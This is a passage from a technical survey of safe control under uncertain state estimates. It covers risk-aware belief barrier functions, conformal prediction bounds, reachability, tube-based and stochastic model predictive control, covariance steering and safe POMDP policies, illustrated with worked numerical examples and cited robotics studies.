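They offer a choice between CVaR and VaR. The sample bound for VaR is simpler, because it is one of the sorted margins. With 200 samples, the empirical 10% quantile is about the 20th lowest margin. To be 95% confident of not overestimating the true quantile, the filter uses the 13th lowest instead. VaR also needs fewer samples at low risk levels. At δ = 1% and 95% confidence, its bound requires 299 samples, while the CVaR bound requires almost 15,000.

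In simulation, an underwater vehicle had to reach a target while an object crossed its path. The vehicle's belief about the object had three peaks. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.1, the vehicle succeeded in 98 of 100 runs with the VaR barrier and collided in 2. With the CVaR barrier, it collided in 1 run and ran out of time in 10. With a barrier on the expected margin, it collided in 70. Some of the CVaR barrier's conservatism comes from its sample bound rather than the risk measure. With 200 samples, the bound assigns about 87% of the tail to the worst possible margin, regardless of the sample values.

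Han and colleagues also ran simulations in which the object moved 20% faster than in the controller's model. Collisions under the VaR barrier rose to 11 in 100. A robust version of the barrier allows the true probability of falling below any given margin to exceed the computed one by up to ℓ. For VaR, this means replacing δ with δ − ℓ. With ℓ = 0.09, the filter used a risk level of 1% instead of 10%, and only one run ended in a collision. The method requires ℓ to be smaller than δ, so a filter with a 10% limit can only allow for errors below ten percentage points. No measurements arrived during any of these simulations, so they tested only how the filter handles a spreading belief.

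### An unknown number of objects

A sonar or depth camera does not report how many objects there are or which object produced each reading. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, handle this with a *random finite set*, a set whose number of elements is random. Without matching readings to objects, their filter estimates a density whose integral over any region is the expected number of objects there. It represents this density with weighted particles. The weights add up to the expected total number of objects, instead of to one as they would in an ordinary particle filter.

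The filter assumes that the objects are independent and their number in any region follows a Poisson distribution. If Λ is the expected number of objects closer to the robot than the safety distance, the probability that there are none is e^(−Λ). A risk limit τ therefore becomes

Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ))

For τ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.051. If 3,000 particles represent three expected objects, each particle has a weight of 0.001, and at most 51 may be inside the safety distance. The barrier function leaves out the 51 particles with the smallest margins and takes a smoothed minimum of the remaining margins.

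A new measurement can add weight inside the safety distance, for example when an object comes out from behind another. Han and colleagues allow for this with a tighter limit τ − ε between measurements. With τ = 5% and ε = 4%, Λ is at most 0.010 before an update, and the original limit still holds afterwards if the update adds no more than 0.041. They acknowledge that their controller does not force the belief back inside the tighter limit before the next measurement, so several bad updates in a row could break the 5% limit.

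In one simulation, a robot had to keep four moving objects within a 50-degree field of view. With a tightened limit of 1%, it lost no objects in 100 runs, and with 20% it failed in 5 runs. Barriers that reduced each cluster of particles to its mean failed in 49 runs, and those that reduced it to its most heavily weighted particle failed in 31.

In another experiment, the robot avoided obstacles of unknown shape using 8,000 particles, and the filter treated every point from the depth sensor as an object. When cylinders approached head-on at 2.5 m/s, the robot never collided in 100 runs, while a baseline barrier had 24 collisions. The baseline treats all points as stationary, so the difference probably comes more from predicting motion than from how risk is handled. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% made almost no difference.

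The hardware tests used a BlueROV2 underwater robot with a 3D sonar in a tank. Motion capture measured the robot's position, because the method assumes that it is known. The sonar delivered five point clouds per second, and the safety filter ran 50 times per second. When an obstacle approached head-on, the robot moved away in time, while the baseline became unsafe. The team then steered the robot by remote control toward wooden slats and another moving robot at about 0.2 m/s, and the filter kept it at a safe distance from both. These were individual runs. Throughout, the filter was allowed to violate its constraint at a heavy penalty so that it always returned an input in time.

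### From one instant to an interval

All these barriers limit the risk at each instant. With a limit of 1%, up to ten of 1,000 particles may be past the wall at any moment. If ten particles cross and return, and ten others cross later, the limit holds throughout, but 2% of the possible trajectories have hit the wall.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) fixes this by recording each particle's lowest margin since the last measurement. A trajectory is safe throughout an interval exactly when its lowest margin is at least zero, so one number per particle is enough. A particle that has hit the wall counts as unsafe until the next measurement, even if it moves back.

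*Conformal prediction* turns these numbers into a probability for the real vehicle. Suppose the vehicle's own lowest margin comes from the same distribution as those of the N particles, and all are independent. If we rank all N + 1 margins from best to worst, the vehicle is equally likely to have any rank. The probability that it does at least as well as the p-th best particle is therefore at least p/(N + 1). To make this at least 1 − δ, the filter chooses

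p = (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 1,000 particles and δ = 1%, p is 991. If at least 991 of the particles stay safe for the whole interval, the vehicle also stays safe with probability at least 99%.

At each control step, the filter updates the lowest margins, sorts the particles and selects the best p. It then solves a quadratic program with one barrier constraint for each selected particle. The program has no constraints for the other particles, nine in this example, so they may hit the wall.

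This works with fewer particles than the earlier bounds because the guarantee averages over all the sets of particles the filter could have drawn, including unlucky ones. A 1% limit requires only 99 particles, but the filter must then account for all of them. With 99 independent particles that all stay safe, the actual risk still exceeds 3% for about one set in twenty.

### How the risk adds up

The guarantee restarts at every measurement, so the risk accumulates over a mission. Vahs and colleagues multiply the probabilities for the individual intervals, which gives an overall probability of at least (1 − δ)^M for M intervals. To guarantee 95% over 50 intervals, δ must be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%.

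| Risk per interval | Fewest particles | Guarantee over 50 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 60.5% |
| 0.1% | 975 | 95% |

The formula printed in the paper for this conversion is wrong because it uses the allowed mission risk in place of the required probability of safety. For the same target, it would allow a 5.8% risk per interval, which guarantees a 5% probability of safety over the whole mission instead of 95%.

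At five measurements per second, 50 intervals last only ten seconds. A sensor twice as fast would give 100 intervals in the same time and lower the guarantee at 1% from 60.5% to 36.6%, even though better information should make the vehicle safer. The bound treats every interval as a new chance to fail, but a vehicle far from any obstacle is hardly at risk in most of them.

Multiplying the safety probabilities of the intervals also assumes that having stayed safe so far does not make the next interval more dangerous. Adding the failure probabilities avoids this assumption. For 50 intervals with a 1% failure probability each, adding guarantees a 50% chance of staying safe for the whole mission, instead of 60.5%. At 0.1% per interval, the two methods almost agree.

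### What the interval guarantee assumes

The conformal argument requires the particles to be independent samples from the true belief. Resampling weakens this independence because it copies particles. After a very precise measurement, 975 particles might be copies of only 20, and the random noise in the motion takes time to separate them. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that independence holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and mention resampling schemes designed to preserve independence.

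The control input also makes the particles' trajectories dependent, because the filter computes one shared input from all of them. The proof treats the trajectories as independent. When a selected particle drifts toward the wall, the filter changes the input to steer it away, but it cannot react in the same way to the random motion of the real vehicle. The particles' lowest margins can therefore be higher than the vehicle's. With thousands of particles and only two or three inputs, the effect is probably small, since the shared input cannot cancel thousands of separate random motions, but the theorem does not account for it.

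The theorem also requires the quadratic program to have a solution at every moment. Suppose the belief about a vehicle in a corridor is so wide that one selected particle is 10 cm from the left wall and another is 10 cm from the right. With the slippage assumed earlier, the reciprocal barrier requires each particle to move away from its wall, but they share one input, so the program has no solution. More particles per interval and a lower δ make such conflicts more likely, because the filter can ignore only a small share of the particles.

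Finally, the mission guarantee assumes that a measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. Suppose 1% of the particles are past the wall and a reading arrives that is nine times as likely there as elsewhere. After resampling, about 8% are past the wall. Vahs and Tumova make the same assumption and describe the exceptions as extreme outliers, but ordinary readings can break it too. With a correct model, the average risk over all possible readings equals the risk before the reading. So if a belief is exactly at its limit and some readings would lower its risk, others must raise it above the limit. The 2026 paper reports no such case in its simulations and experiments. This is plausible for beliefs that stay well inside their limit, but it does not justify the assumption at the limit, where the guarantee matters most.

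### A controller that looks for information

A safety filter can leave a poorly localised robot stuck, as happened to the drone that stopped in front of an obstacle. To reach its goal, the robot may first have to go somewhere else to find out where it is. Vahs and colleagues give this task to a separate controller between an ordinary goal-seeking controller and the safety filter.

The method measures uncertainty as the radius of a ball around the mean. Conformal prediction sets the radius so that the ball contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Entropy, the more common measure, is no use here because its usual particle approximation depends only on the weights, so it gives the same value for equally weighted particles whether they are in one spot or spread over a building.

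The information-gathering controller uses a *belief control Lyapunov function* W. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from a target, and some input must always be able to reduce it. Here the target is a sufficiently small ball, and W is positive until the belief reaches it. In the version used for most of the tests, some input must lower the expected value of W by at least η at each step (or by W itself, if that is smaller). The expected number of steps to localise the robot is then at most W/η, rounded up. The controller picks the input closest to the goal-seeking controller's output among those that achieve this reduction.

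Writing such a function by hand for thousands of particles is impractical, so Vahs and colleagues obtained it by reinforcement learning. In training, each step costs one point plus the amount by which the ball is too large. W is the expected total cost from a given belief, with later costs discounted. They prove that W meets the Lyapunov conditions if it is exactly optimal and not too large, but a trained network only approximates the optimum. In a toy problem with two particles, the required decrease held for 95% of sampled beliefs, but every simulated run still ended with the robot localised.

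The safety filter can still block the information-gathering controller. In one simulated case, the robot stood still until time ran out because the direct route would have moved many particles through the unsafe area. To get the robot moving again, the controller temporarily ignores the goal if W goes more than a second without falling, and takes the direction that reduces W fastest. This freed the robot in that case, but there is no proof that it always will.

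### What each module contributes

The main simulations used two tasks. In the light-dark task, a robot on a line must stop near zero and avoid everything beyond x = 10. It starts anywhere between −10 and 10, and its position sensor is most accurate at the edge of the forbidden area. In the antenna task, a robot in the plane measures only its distance to an antenna. The filter allowed a risk of 1% per interval, and the team ran each method 100 times per task. The table gives percentages of runs. The first row is for two planners that search a tree of possible future actions and observations.

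| Method | Light-dark: reached goal | Stayed safe | Both | Antenna: reached goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tree-search planner | 66 | 79 | 56 | 0 | 99–100 | 0 |
| Goal-seeking controller only | 51 | 100 | 51 | 53 | 37 | 33 |
| With safety filter | 51 | 100 | 51 | 5 | 98 | 5 |
| With information gathering | 100 | 3 | 3 | 97 | 41 | 40 |
| With both | 99 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 95 |

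Information gathering without the safety filter performed very badly in the light-dark task because the best place to take a measurement is next to the forbidden area. In the antenna task, the safety filter without information gathering kept the robot safe, but the robot nearly always got stuck.

The planners' results show why it helps to run the modules at different rates. With one-second planning steps, one planner reached the light-dark goal in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%. With 0.1-second steps, it reached the goal in 66% and stayed safe in 79%. Short steps let a planner react quickly but not look far ahead. The comparison between the planners and the new method is somewhat uneven. The planners maximised a reward for being close to the goal, which discourages detours to gather information, and they limited an expected cost instead of a collision probability. The new method's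 information-gathering controller had also been trained in each environment beforehand.

In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and its sensor gave a wrong reading 1% of the time. The risk limit was 10% per interval because, given its initial belief, the robot would not have moved under a stricter one. A run could last up to ten seconds, or 50 intervals, over which the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 0.5%. In simulation, the robot stayed safe in 87 to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. Even if the mission bound is valid, it is too weak to be useful in this task, and the evidence for safety comes from the simulations.

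With η = 2, the robot localised itself early, stayed safe in 97% of runs and travelled 7.2 m on average. With η = 0.4, it delayed some measurements until it could take them along its route. Its average path fell to 4.2 m, but only 88% of runs were safe. With η = 0.1, the bound on the expected localisation time was about 800 measurements, far more than a run allowed, and the robot reached its goal less often.

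For the hardware test, Vahs and colleagues used a platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, like a spacecraft drifting in two dimensions. The scenario was a robot whose cameras had failed. It had a map and a motion sensor that detected when it hit a wall. Its velocity came from motion capture with added noise. The belief consisted of 8,000 particles with four state variables each, or 32,000 numbers. The safety filter ran 50 times per second and the information-gathering controller ran ten times per second.

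In one run, the goal was behind a narrow corridor. The platform bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, which narrowed the belief enough for the platform to pass through the corridor, and a second bump at 41 seconds fixed its position along the other axis. In another scenario, the team started the platform at two places within the same initial belief. It needed one bump to reach the goal from one start and three from the other. The team trained the controller only in simulation, and it needed no retraining between scenarios. As with the underwater robot, these are individual demonstrations. They show that the method can run in real time on a belief of this size, but not how often it would fail.

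## Reachability and predictive control from state estimates

If the vehicle's input is its acceleration instead of its velocity, the distance to the wall is no longer a valid barrier function. Suppose the vehicle can brake at up to 4 m/s² and a disturbance can push it forward at up to 0.1 m/s², which leaves 3.9 m/s² of reliable braking. At 2 m/s it needs 0.51 m to stop, so at x = 1.6 m no input can prevent a collision, even though the margin is still 0.4 m.

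A controller can recognise states from which failure is unavoidable only by using the model to look ahead. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes these states before the machine starts, while predictive control looks ahead during operation by planning a new trajectory at every step.

### The best worst-case future margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a *value function* over a period that ends at time T:

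V(x, t) = min over disturbances, max over inputs, of the smallest h(x(s)) for s between t and T

V is the smallest margin the machine will have between now and T if the controller maximizes that margin and the disturbance minimizes it. The disturbance may depend on the present input but not on later ones. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set from which a controller can guarantee safety until T.

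The accelerating vehicle has a closed formula. If it is moving toward the wall at speed v and has time to stop before T, its best option is to brake fully, so

V = 2 − x − v²/7.8

At 2 m/s, V is 0.09 m at x = 1.4 m and −0.11 m at x = 1.6 m. The hand-written margin for the cart in the CVaR tests used the same stopping-distance calculation.

Most machines have no such formula, so software computes V backwards in time on a grid of states. At time T, V equals h. At each earlier time step, V at a grid point is the smaller of the current margin and the value one step later under the best input and the worst disturbance. With 100 grid points per state variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion. At eight bytes per number, a trillion points take 8 terabytes for a single time step. A quadrotor has twelve state variables, which is far too many for a plain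 grid.

A controller that leaves the driver alone until V reaches zero and then brakes fully would switch abruptly. A *control barrier-value function* B gives a smoother rule. B is defined like V, except that it multiplies the margin at each future time s by e^(γ(s−t)), where γ is a constant the designer chooses. This factor is always positive, so B and V have the same sign and certify the same safe set. B also satisfies a barrier condition, dB/dt ≥ −γB under the worst disturbance, which a safety filter can enforce with a quadratic program. The designer can therefore compute a barrier function instead of guessing one.

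### A value function for the estimate

Jahanshahi and Chen extend this construction to machines that measure only part of their state. They compute B for the estimate instead of the true state. The estimate is known exactly, so the controller can look up B at a single point instead of searching over all the states the machine might be in. The estimate has as many components as the state, so the grid is no larger than before. A grid over Gaussian beliefs would need 14 dimensions for a robot with four state variables.

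The case study is a point mass that moves in a plane among round obstacles of radius 2. The state consists of two positions and two velocities. The input can accelerate the mass by up to 4 along each axis, and the disturbance by up to 0.1. The sensor measures only position, with an error of up to 0.1 along each axis.

The design starts by calibrating the estimation error. Jahanshahi and Chen simulated 500 runs, recorded the true states, and noted the largest error in each run. For a 95% guarantee, conformal prediction takes the 476th smallest of these 500 values, which was 0.074 for the position and velocity errors combined. Each run counts as one sample, so errors within a run need not be independent. The guarantee covers a whole five-second run, whereas that of the 2026 particle architecture weakens with every measurement. However, the 95% is an average over runs, so the error could exceed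 the bound more often from some starting points than from others.

The calibration covers only the sampling times, which are 0.02 seconds apart. Between samples, the method increases the error bound at a rate derived from the dynamics. It then defines the margin of an estimate as the smallest value of h among all states within the bound, which in effect makes each obstacle slightly larger.

The estimate also moves independently of the input, because the estimator keeps correcting it toward the measurements. Jahanshahi and Chen treat this correction as a disturbance. In the case study, the estimator corrects the position at a rate of twice the difference between the reading and the estimate. With their sensor noise bound of 0.132, the disturbance is at most 2 × (0.074 + 0.132), or about 0.41. They compute B for the worst disturbance within this bound. During operation, a safety filter enforces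 the resulting barrier condition.

The paper shows one run, in which the system passes through the gap between the enlarged obstacles and reaches its goal. It reports that the system was safe more often than the guaranteed 95%, but gives neither the rate nor the number of trials.

The paper's equations suggest that the guarantee is more fragile than the worst-case calculation implies. The estimator corrects its position estimate but not its velocity estimate, so a disturbance that pushes steadily in one direction at 0.1 for five seconds produces a velocity error of 0.5. That is nearly seven times the calibrated bound, although the disturbance never exceeds its limit. The calibration runs used random disturbances, which mostly cancel out over time, so a steady wind would violate the assumption that the new run resembles them. The growth rate between samples, set to 0.0146 per second, also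 looks too low, because the disturbance alone can change the velocity error at 0.1 per second. This matters less, because the intervals are so short that a valid rate would add only about 0.01 to the bound.

Calibration also requires the true state, which the robot cannot measure in operation. Jahanshahi and Chen limit the method to settings where full-state data are available beforehand, for example from a simulator or a motion capture room. The data should come from the same controller that will run later. Since that controller depends on the error bound, they repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing. In the case study, the input cancels out of the error equation, so repeating the calibration made no difference.

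### A tube around the plan

*Model predictive control* plans a sequence of inputs over a fixed number of steps, applies the first one, and plans again at the next step. With an uncertain state, the true trajectory will differ from the plan. *Robust output feedback model predictive control of constrained linear systems* (Mayne, Allgöwer and colleagues, 2006) bounds this difference in advance for linear systems with bounded disturbances and sensor noise. The bound forms a tube around the planned path, and the planner has to keep the whole tube inside the safe set.

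Return to the vehicle whose input is its velocity, and let it move in steps of one second:

x⁺ = x + u + w

Here x⁺ is the next position and w is slippage of at most 0.1 m. The sensor reads y = x + v, where v is now noise of at most 0.1 m. The scheme involves three positions: the true position x, the estimate x̂ and the planned position x̄, which follows the model without noise. At each step, an observer adds u and half the difference between the reading and the old estimate to the estimate. The input is the planned input minus half the vehicle's estimated lead over the plan, u = ū − 0.5(x̂ − x̄).

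The *estimation error* x − x̂ halves at every step and then changes by w − 0.5v, which is at most 0.15 m. It can never grow beyond 0.3 m, because 0.3/2 + 0.15 = 0.3. The *tracking error* x̂ − x̄ also halves at every step, and the observer's correction then adds half the estimation error and half the sensor noise, which total at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 m. The tracking error therefore stays within 0.4 m.

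Together the errors are at most 0.7 m, so the planned path must not go past 1.3 m if the vehicle is to stay below 2 m. The plan must also leave some of the input unused, because the feedback term can take up to 0.2 m per step (half of 0.4 m). If the vehicle can move at most 1 m per step, the plan may use only 0.8 m.

The planner only has to solve an ordinary predictive control problem with tighter limits. Balandat tested this on Mayne and colleagues' double integrator example in *Interpolation in Output-Feedback Tube-Based Robust MPC*. With a horizon of 13 steps, the quadratic program took 5.3 milliseconds on average. Balandat then changed the condition on the end of the plan so that it could combine two fallback controllers instead of relying on one. This allowed a horizon of 6 steps and reduced the average time to 2.8 milliseconds, with almost no loss of performance.

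The 0.7 m margin is larger than necessary, because the two errors cannot both reach their maximum in the same direction. A reading that is too high moves the estimate ahead of both the plan and the true position, so the two resulting errors have opposite signs. At each step, the total error x − x̄ halves, and then half the estimation error plus the slippage is added. The added amount is at most 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 m, so the total error stays within 0.5 m and the plan may go as far as 1.5 m.

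*A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (Lorenzetti and Pavone, 2019) uses such a joint tube. On the double integrator, the original scheme tightened the limits on the two states by 33% and 82% more than this one, and the limit on the input by 59% more. In simulations without disturbances from 1,000 starting points, the original scheme's cost was 41% higher on average.

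The original scheme has an advantage near the limits because it can choose where the planned path begins. If the vehicle's estimate is 1.7 m, the plan can start at 1.3 m, since the tube allows a tracking error of 0.4 m. Lorenzetti and Pavone start the first plan at the estimate, so the vehicle's initial estimate can be at most 1.5 m. They found the same pattern in the double integrator, where the original scheme could start from more states near the upper limits and fewer elsewhere.

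They also reduced computing the tube to a single linear program and applied the method to a simulated wind turbine with ten state variables. A reachability grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁰ points for that model. The tube scales better because it relies on linear dynamics and on limits given by linear inequalities. Frekhaug, Sanjurjo-Rivo and Soler (2022) propose an output-feedback tube for landing on asteroids because a deep-space probe has little computing power and the method only requires solving a quadratic program on board.

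### Why a first plan leads to a next one

A predictive controller that finds a plan now might not find one at the next step. Tube methods prevent this by requiring each plan to end in a *terminal set*, where a simple known controller can satisfy the tightened limits forever. For the vehicle with velocity as its input, any planned position up to the limit is in this set, because the vehicle can stand still there. At the next step, the controller can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one step of standing still. It therefore always has at least one valid plan, provided the errors start inside the tube and the noise stays within its bounds. This property is called *recursive feasibility*.

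The tube also depends on the model being right. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) shows that when a linear system's parameters are uncertain, the estimation error includes the parameter errors multiplied by the state and the input. Suppose the vehicle moves 10% further than commanded and the commands never exceed 0.5 m per step. Each step then adds at most 0.05 m of error. The bound on the estimation error increases from 0.3 to 0.4 m and the total from 0.5 to 0.7 m, so even with the joint tube the plan must stop at 1.3 m. The paper's method adjusts the tube as the controller learns the parameters, using a bound on the initial estimation error that never increases.

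*Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints* (2025) covers model errors that have their own dynamics. It designs the estimator and the feedback controller to keep the tube small, and proves recursive feasibility. For nonlinear systems, *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2021) computes bounds on the estimation error during operation and adjusts the size of the tube accordingly. When the measurements agree well with the model, the tube can be narrower than the worst case over all runs would require.

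### Chance constraints along the plan

If the noise has a known distribution, the planner can replace the worst-case tube with a probabilistic one. *Stochastic tube MPC with state estimation* shows how to do this for a linear system. The model and the estimator determine the distribution of every future error before planning begins, so the designer can convert each chance constraint into an ordinary limit on the planned path. The controller again solves a quadratic program.

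Suppose the vehicle's slippage and sensor noise are Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and both gains remain at 0.5. The standard deviation of the difference between the true and planned positions then settles at 8.9 cm. The plan may go as far as 1.89 m with a 10% risk limit at each step and 1.79 m with a 1% limit, compared with 1.5 m under the joint worst-case tube.

Recursive feasibility is harder to obtain here because a single large Gaussian disturbance can put the vehicle where no plan meets the limit. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) avoids this by planning for the mean of the state and handling the random deviation separately. If the first planning problem, which starts from the mean of the initial state, has a solution, every later one does too, whatever the distribution of the noise. However, the method does not replan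 from where the vehicle ends up after a large disturbance, so the feedback controller has to bring it back toward the old plan.

### Steering a distribution

*Covariance steering* plans the spread of the trajectories as well as their mean. For example, the designer can require the vehicle to arrive at 1.5 m on average, with a standard deviation of at most 20 cm. The designer optimises the planned inputs and feedback gains together, usually before the machine starts, subject to chance constraints on the state and input.

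With output feedback, the usual calculation adds two parts:

covariance of the true state = covariance of the estimate + covariance of the estimation error

The covariance of the true state is the sum of the covariance of the state estimate and the covariance of the filter's error. The feedback gains affect only the first, and designers compute the second beforehand. If the filter's error variance in position is 0.02 m², for instance, no choice of gains can bring the standard deviation of the true position below 14 cm.

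This addition is valid only if the estimate and its error are uncorrelated, as they are for a Kalman filter with the optimal gain on a linear system. Qi and Oguri (2026), in *On Covariance Steering with Nonlinear Measurements*, show the effect of deliberately using a smaller gain, a practice called *underweighting* that dates back at least to the Space Shuttle. Engineers do this with nonlinear sensors because a very precise reading can make an extended Kalman filter overcorrect and diverge.

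Adding the variance of the estimate to the variance of its error can understate the true variance when the filter underweights measurements. Suppose, in one dimension, that every run starts with the same estimate, the true positions have a variance of 0.04 m² around it, and the sensor noise has the same variance. The optimal gain is 0.5. After the measurement, the estimates and their errors each have a variance of 0.02 m² across runs, for a total of 0.04 m². With an underweighting factor of 0.7, the gain drops to 0.41 and the total to 0.034 m². But taking a measurement doesn't move the vehicle, so the true variance is still 0.04 m². The sum leaves out the correlation between the estimate and its error, so a chance constraint based on 0.034 m² would be too lenient.

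Qi and Oguri therefore compute the covariance of the true state and the estimate jointly, and show that the planning problem remains convex. They tested the method on a simulated spacecraft approaching another from 1.5 km to 200 m. Its sensor measured only the direction to the target, with an error of 20 arcseconds. The spacecraft had to stay inside a cone with a half-angle of 10 degrees, with a risk limit of 0.1%. Each design went through 10,000 simulated runs:

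- With the conventional calculation and no underweighting, the filter's errors were initially much larger than predicted. Many runs left the cone, and the final spread exceeded its limit.
- With an underweighting factor of 0.7, the filter's predictions became much more accurate, but the final spread still exceeded the limit because the calculation left out the correlation.
- The joint calculation predicted the final spread closely and met the limit, using about the same amount of propellant.

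The third design also needed a correction during flight. An extended Kalman filter recomputes its gain at each new estimate, so the actual gains differ from those in the plan. Without a controller term to compensate for this, the joint calculation produced a much larger mismatch in the final positions than the conventional methods did. Qi and Oguri attribute this to its greater dependence on the filter gain. With the correction, its mismatch was about a tenth of that of the conventional methods. The simulation used linear dynamics to isolate the effect of the sensor, so it does not test errors in the motion model.

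Because the controller in this study uses all past estimates, a plan with 13 inputs has up to 91 gain matrices. *On the Optimality of Markovian Policies for Chance-Constrained Covariance Steering* (2026) examines when feedback from the present state alone is enough, which would need only 13. It extends its result to output feedback, but the proof assumes that the estimate and its error are independent, which is not true for an underweighted filter.

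Covariance steering normally requires a model of the dynamics to predict the state's spread at every future step. *Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback* (Moustroufis and Tsiotras, 2026) replaces the model with recorded inputs and outputs for linear systems. The method requires an estimate of the noise in those recordings, and it has been tested only in simulation.

### Foresight, computing time and missing plans

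A reachability value function indicates whether the machine can still avoid danger, but it does not choose a route. A filter based on it can therefore leave the machine stuck in front of an obstacle, as a belief barrier can. A predictive planner can choose a detour if the detour fits within the planning horizon.

The fast linear tube methods require a convex safe set, but the free space around an obstacle is not convex. To use them, a designer first has to replace the obstacle with a flat boundary, which often determines which side the robot will pass on. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle obstacles of any shape, as long as the grid is small enough to compute.

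None of these controllers plans motion to improve its measurements. The linear tubes use a fixed error bound, and covariance steering fixes the filter's gains before it plans the motion, which Qi and Oguri state as an assumption. Their planner therefore gets no benefit from a manoeuvre that would reveal the distance to the target, even though such manoeuvres are useful when a sensor measures only direction. The 2026 particle architecture has a separate controller for improving measurements.

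Reachability requires the most computation beforehand but little during operation, when the controller looks up a value and solves a small quadratic program. Covariance steering can do all its optimisation in advance. A tube controller must solve a larger program at each step, but this takes a few milliseconds, which is fast enough for many machines. Planning over the beliefs of a nonlinear system takes far longer, as the earlier comparison with belief barriers showed.

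The methods also differ in what happens when no safe option exists. In Jahanshahi and Chen's method, the value function accounts for the input limits, so the filter has a solution wherever B is nonnegative and differentiable. A larger error bound shrinks this region, and outside it the method guarantees neither a solution nor safety. Jahanshahi and Chen note that the software can detect the failure and relax the constraint by a penalised amount, but any nonzero relaxation cancels the guarantee. A tube controller that has a plan at the start will have one at every later step, as long as disturbances stay within their bound. With covariance steering, engineers can identify an impossible requirement during design, when they can still change the sensor or the target. But the gains are precomputed, so the method provides no new plan if the run departs from the model.

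The model can also be used to predict how safe an existing controller will be. In *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, Feng, An and Xu (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability that a system stays safe, given observations that it was in certain regions at certain past times. They bound the probability of the observations and the probability of the observations together with a later failure, then divide the second bound by the first. After five observations, the lower bound on safety rose from 50% to 96% in one of their nine benchmarks and fell from 70% to 12% in another. The updates took 0.2 to 5.6 seconds. Feng and colleagues leave changing the controller's inputs to future work.

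## Safe policies for finite partially observable models

Tube controllers and covariance steering never take a detour to get a better measurement. A planner can weigh such a detour against its cost if the problem has a finite number of states, actions and possible readings. The standard model for these problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies:

- the probability T(s′|s, a) that action a takes the system from state s to state s′
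- the probability O(z|s′) of getting the reading z in state s′
- the cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s
- the initial belief b, which gives each state a probability

After action a and reading z, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(z|s′) · Σ_s T(s′|s, a) b(s) / N

where N makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the predict-and-correct cycle of the Bayes filter. With a finite list of states, software can compute it exactly and needs neither a Gaussian nor particles.

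### Two doors and an unreliable sensor

A robot faces two doors, and a single hazard is equally likely to be behind either one. The robot can take a sensor reading, open a door or leave. The hazard does not move, and each reading independently indicates the correct door with probability 85%.

If the first reading indicates the left door, the robot can be 85% confident that the hazard is there. A second agreeing reading raises the confidence to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 97.0%, and a third raises it to 99.5%. A reading that disagrees cancels an earlier one, so the belief depends only on how many more readings indicate one door than the other.

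Ten readings can form 1,024 different sequences, but these lead to only 11 different beliefs. Sequences that end in the same belief also give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. A *policy* can therefore map beliefs to actions without storing the whole history. (If a constraint covers a whole run, the best action can also depend on how much risk the robot took earlier.)

### Four ways to limit the danger

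Suppose opening the wrong door costs 100. Planning papers use costs instead of margins, so CVaR here is the average of the highest costs.

| Agreeing readings | Confidence | Probability of failure | Expected cost of opening | Average cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 15 | 100 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.55% | 0.55 | 5.5 |

A 5% limit on the *probability of failure* allows opening after two agreeing readings, and a 1% limit after three. A limit of 10 on the *expected cost* allows opening after two, but the same limit on the *CVaR* over the worst 10% of outcomes requires three. If the hazard cost 1,000, the expected-cost limit would also require three readings, but the probability limits would require the same number as before.

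A rule that forbids every possible failure never lets the robot open a door, because even twenty agreeing readings could all be wrong, though with probability below one in 10¹⁵. The robot can only keep taking readings or leave.

### What a computer can and cannot solve

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) cites two results on how hard it is to find policies for these models. Finding the policy with the best expected discounted reward over an unlimited time is undecidable in general, even with a fully known model, so no algorithm can solve every case. Finding a policy that reaches its goal with probability one and has no chance of failure is decidable but EXPTIME-complete, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

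The strictest requirement is easier in this sense because it depends only on which states are possible, not how likely they are. A model with n states has infinitely many beliefs but only 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states. For 37 states, this is still about 137 billion.

Discounting makes an approximate answer possible, because rewards far in the future hardly count. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for how far ahead a planner has to look. With rewards between 0 and 100, a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerated error of 1, the planner has to look 162 steps ahead. The tolerance also applies to the safety requirement, so if the user asks for a total reward of at least 50 with probability 95%, the computed policy guarantees only 49 with that probability.

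### Point-based solvers and tree search

A *point-based solver* uses the full model to compute a policy for every belief before the robot starts. The expected cost of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief. For example, opening the left door has an expected cost of 100 times the probability that the hazard is there. The solver therefore stores plans with their costs in each state and, for any belief, picks the plan with the lowest expected cost. To limit the number of plans, it improves them only at a sample of beliefs. Vahs and colleagues consider these methods effective for small, discrete problems but too demanding in time and memory for most robots.

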